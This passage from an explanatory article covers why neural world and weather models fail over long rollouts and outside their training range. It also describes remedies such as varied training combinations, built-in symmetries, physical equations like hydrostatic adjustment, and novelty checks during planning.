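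| Pangu-Weather | The seasons disappeared and the weather settled into a fixed state | In most variables, after 121 to 533 days |
| SFNO | The seasons continued | For the whole two years |

Models that became unstable tended to exaggerate fine detail, while the stable ones removed noise from their inputs. Aurora, a model from Microsoft, was the most robust. It returned to realistic forecasts even when the researchers replaced its starting weather with a picture of a cat. Throughout a one-year rollout, its states were hardly closer to the nearest training example than to the second nearest, so it wasn't copying weather from its training data.

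This return to the familiar helps correct the errors that accumulate in a long rollout. But a model that treats a cat as noise may also treat a record temperature as noise. Aurora made hot extremes too mild over longer rollouts, though Lehmann and colleagues didn't test whether its noise removal was the cause.

Rollouts can also decay. In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied models that predict a compressed description of a scene. If each step shrinks the differences between possible states by 1%, then 92% of the difference remains after the eight steps of a training clip, a loss that is easy to overlook, but only about 60% remains after 50 steps. The predictions for two pendulums that started in different positions gradually converge. Two standard kinds of predictor shrank the differences in all five simulated worlds tested.

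### More varied combinations

Training on more combinations of familiar things can move the limit a long way, as it did in the experiments with falling and rolling objects. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, concluded that the variety of combinations matters, not just the number of examples. With enough variety, the networks they trained learned to represent a picture as a sum of parts, with one part for, say, "red" and another for "square". They proved that a network with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 parts. Adding a constant to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves the sums unchanged, so 19 well-chosen combinations determine all 100.

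Sums work less well when the parts affect each other. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) examines tasks described by three choices, each with several options. A robot that had seen every option at least once still did poorly if its training set was small. It did better on a new task if it had seen more of that task's pairs of options. With five options per choice, there are 125 tasks, but a set of 25 can include every pair. When demonstrations were scarce, concentrating them on such a set worked better than spreading them over all the tasks.

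Even familiar states and actions can be hard to combine, especially when objects touch. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of experts doing one task, such as pushing a block, and tested them on another in the same world, such as avoiding the block. Models given exact positions usually had little trouble with free movement, but their errors often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in tasks where objects touched. Models that worked from pictures could do badly even without contact, as one trained on pushing the block did when tested on avoiding it.

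Expert recordings also encourage a model to ignore the action. An expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so the model can predict the next state from the current state alone, learning p(s′ | s) instead of p(s′ | s, a). When Nam and colleagues changed the action but kept the state the same, predictions changed least in the situations where experts had behaved most uniformly.

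In all these cases, people list the parts and decide which combinations to record. This is manageable for a robot choosing among a few objects and places, but the parts of an arbitrary street scene are harder to identify.

### Built-in symmetry and structure

Designers can also build a known regularity into a network so that it doesn't have to learn it. If turning a scene turns everything that happens in it by the same angle, the network f should satisfy

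f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where g is the turn and x is the scene. Convolutional networks are equivariant to shifts, and this one is equivariant to turns. If it learns how a ball rolls to the right, it also knows how one rolls upwards on the same flat table, with exactly the same error.

Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested this with small models trained on a limited range of orientations. For every rollout length tested, the equivariant model's error was the same at every orientation, to within the computer's numerical precision. Its error was also 4.5 to 7.4 times smaller than that of the ordinary model used for comparison, although the ordinary model was at least as good on the orientations seen in training.

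The outside knowledge here is the symmetry, and it has to be true of the world. For a ball falling under gravity, turning the scene on its side gives the wrong answer. The symmetry also has to connect the new case to an old one. Rotation doesn't change a ball's speed, so it can't help with a ball moving at 5 units if all the training balls were slower. A symmetry between cameras moving at different constant velocities would help. A ball moving at 3 units appears to move at 5 to a camera moving the opposite way at 2, and the law of inertia is the same for that camera as for a stationary one. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) pursues a related idea by building symmetries that unfold over time into a model's memory.

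Yalovetzky and colleagues built a more general piece of physics into their model, LeHami. It describes each state by quantities that act like position and momentum, and updates them with a method physicists use for systems without friction. The update can stretch or twist a region of possible states but can't reduce its volume, so the states can't all move closer together. Given the same description of the scene, LeHami predicted positions better than two standard predictors in four of the five worlds over long rollouts, but the standard predictors did better in two worlds over short ones.

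This guarantee doesn't make the predictions accurate. A separate model with a richer description of the scene, based on three frames, still did better than LeHami in four of the five worlds. Friction would also break the assumption, since a real pendulum loses energy and eventually hangs still, no matter where it started.

### Adding a physical equation

Xin Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, added an equation to a weather model that was already trained. The pressure at two heights and the temperature between them can't vary independently. The distance between the heights with pressures p₁ and p₂ is approximately

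Z₂ − Z₁ = (RT / g) ln(p₁ / p₂)

where T is the average temperature in between, adjusted for humidity, R is a constant for air and g is the strength of gravity. At 200 K, about −73°C, the layer between 100 and 50 hPa is roughly 4.1 km thick. A network that predicts heights and temperatures separately can contradict this.

The researchers ran FourCastNet 3, a much newer version of the model in the hurricane experiment. In all 20 runs they examined first, the heights and temperatures began to disagree well before the forecast broke down, typically by 66 days. When the disagreement began, the average temperature near the ground still looked normal. Their correction, HADRIAN, acts only once the disagreement passes a threshold. It then moves the heights up to a tenth of the way towards agreement at each step, and limits extreme winds high above the tropics and abnormal temperatures near the ground.

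All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, while none of the 40 uncorrected runs did. Five other corrected runs continued for 50 years. In a further test, all 20 runs failed without the adjustment to the heights. Without the wind limit, 12 of the 20 failed, so the equation wasn't enough on its own.

The outside knowledge was the equation and normal ranges from 2000 to 2015. The method lets the model run for much longer, but those ranges limit it to a climate that stays the same, so it cannot follow a warming one. The method also failed on FuXi, whose rollouts go wrong in several ways at once.

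Combining physics and networks more thoroughly doesn't guarantee stability either. NeuralGCM uses a physics-based solver for large-scale air movements and networks for the rest. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which NeuralGCM stayed stable for 40 simulated years from 22 of 37 starting points.

### Checking predictions during use

When a robot plans with a neural simulator, it can try many sequences of actions in the simulator and choose the one that ends nearest the goal. A search like this can easily pick a sequence for which the simulator is wrong in a convenient way. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a second network that compresses and restores each predicted state. It restores unfamiliar states poorly, so they used its error as a novelty score and chose the plan with the lowest value of

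(distance from the goal) + w × (sum of the novelty scores)

In simulated tests, this reduced the final distance from the goal by 42% for arranging cloth, 27% for rope and 7% for loose particles. These figures are probably too favourable, because each comes from only five scenes and uses whichever of four values of w worked best for that material. For the particles, one of the other values gave a worse result than using no checker.

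The checker learned from the same data as the simulator, so it needed almost no outside knowledge, but it also can't extend the simulator beyond that data. The robot succeeds more often because it avoids unfamiliar situations. In the ball example, a checker like this would give a higher score to a clip where the ball slows to 4 units than to a correct one where it stays at 5. A checker that tested the law of inertia would score the correct clip higher, but somebody would have to supply the law.

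New observations are another source of outside knowledge. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) compares the state a model predicted with the state that occurred, and treats a large gap as a sign that the world has changed. This could detect that a ball has rolled into syrup, even if the scene looks familiar until the ball slows down. The model can then adapt. *MEND* (2026) describes a system that either corrects the suspicious parts of a prediction immediately or saves them for further training.

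### Are these limits of neural networks?

A sceptic could reply that all these failures come from narrow data and poor training methods and show little about neural networks in general. For rollouts, this is largely right. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora that differed in one choice at a time. The standard version, which predicts the next state directly, remained stable for four years. A version that predicted the change from the present state blew up after 72 days. Removing certain connections that carry information past the middle of the network raised the model's single-step error by only about 11%, but its seasons began to fail after as little as eight days.

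*HorizonDrive* (2026) trains a driving-video model to recover from its own mistakes. The model's image quality stayed stable through 19 successive stretches of video, while a competing method's fell steadily. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), existing remedies reduce the accumulation of errors but do not eliminate it.

The reply works less well for extrapolation, because more data from the training range can't settle what happens outside it. Examples between −1 and 1 fit both y = x² and a rule that follows the same curve up to 1 and then continues along the tangent. People face this problem as much as neural networks do. Choosing between the two rules requires an assumption, such as that simple formulas are more likely. ReLU networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines, and imposing a symmetry or an equation replaces that tendency with a better-informed assumption.

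The limit on extrapolation isn't special to neural networks, and better training can't remove it unless it brings in new data or a new assumption. When an ordinary network does extrapolate well, its built-in preference happens to suit the problem, as a preference for straight lines suits motion under the law of inertia.

### What the theorems leave open

Xu and colleagues' proof covers very wide ReLU networks trained in a way that barely changes each weight. Large video and language models usually rely on attention, which can multiply one part of an input by another, so their graphs needn't be made up of straight lines. They also rescale the signal between layers, so making an input ten times larger doesn't necessarily make the signal ten times larger.

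The theorem about shrinking signals assumes deep ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, trained in infinitely small steps. It shows that the output will be small if an unfamiliar input misses a narrow set of patterns at some layer. The experiments suggest that unfamiliar inputs do miss these patterns, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Adding the usual kinds of rescaling didn't change the results in small image networks, but the largest networks in the study were tiny compared with current models.

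The proofs about symmetry and volume hold at any size because they depend on the network's structure, but they apply only if the network keeps that structure exactly.

It is also hard to say which inputs these results would apply to for a large pretrained model. A ball moving at 5 units is outside the range of a few million simulated clips, but internet videos show many things moving at different speeds, and a model trained on them may represent the ball as lying between familiar examples. A language model can also work through a problem in steps. It can find 3² by multiplying 3 by 3 instead of extending a curve, so a theorem about a single pass through a network doesn't settle what it can do.

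Uselis and colleagues tested two kinds of pretrained image model, DINO and CLIP, on new combinations of familiar features. Both did better than chance but were far from perfect, which suggests that broad training had given them only part of the structure needed to combine features freely.
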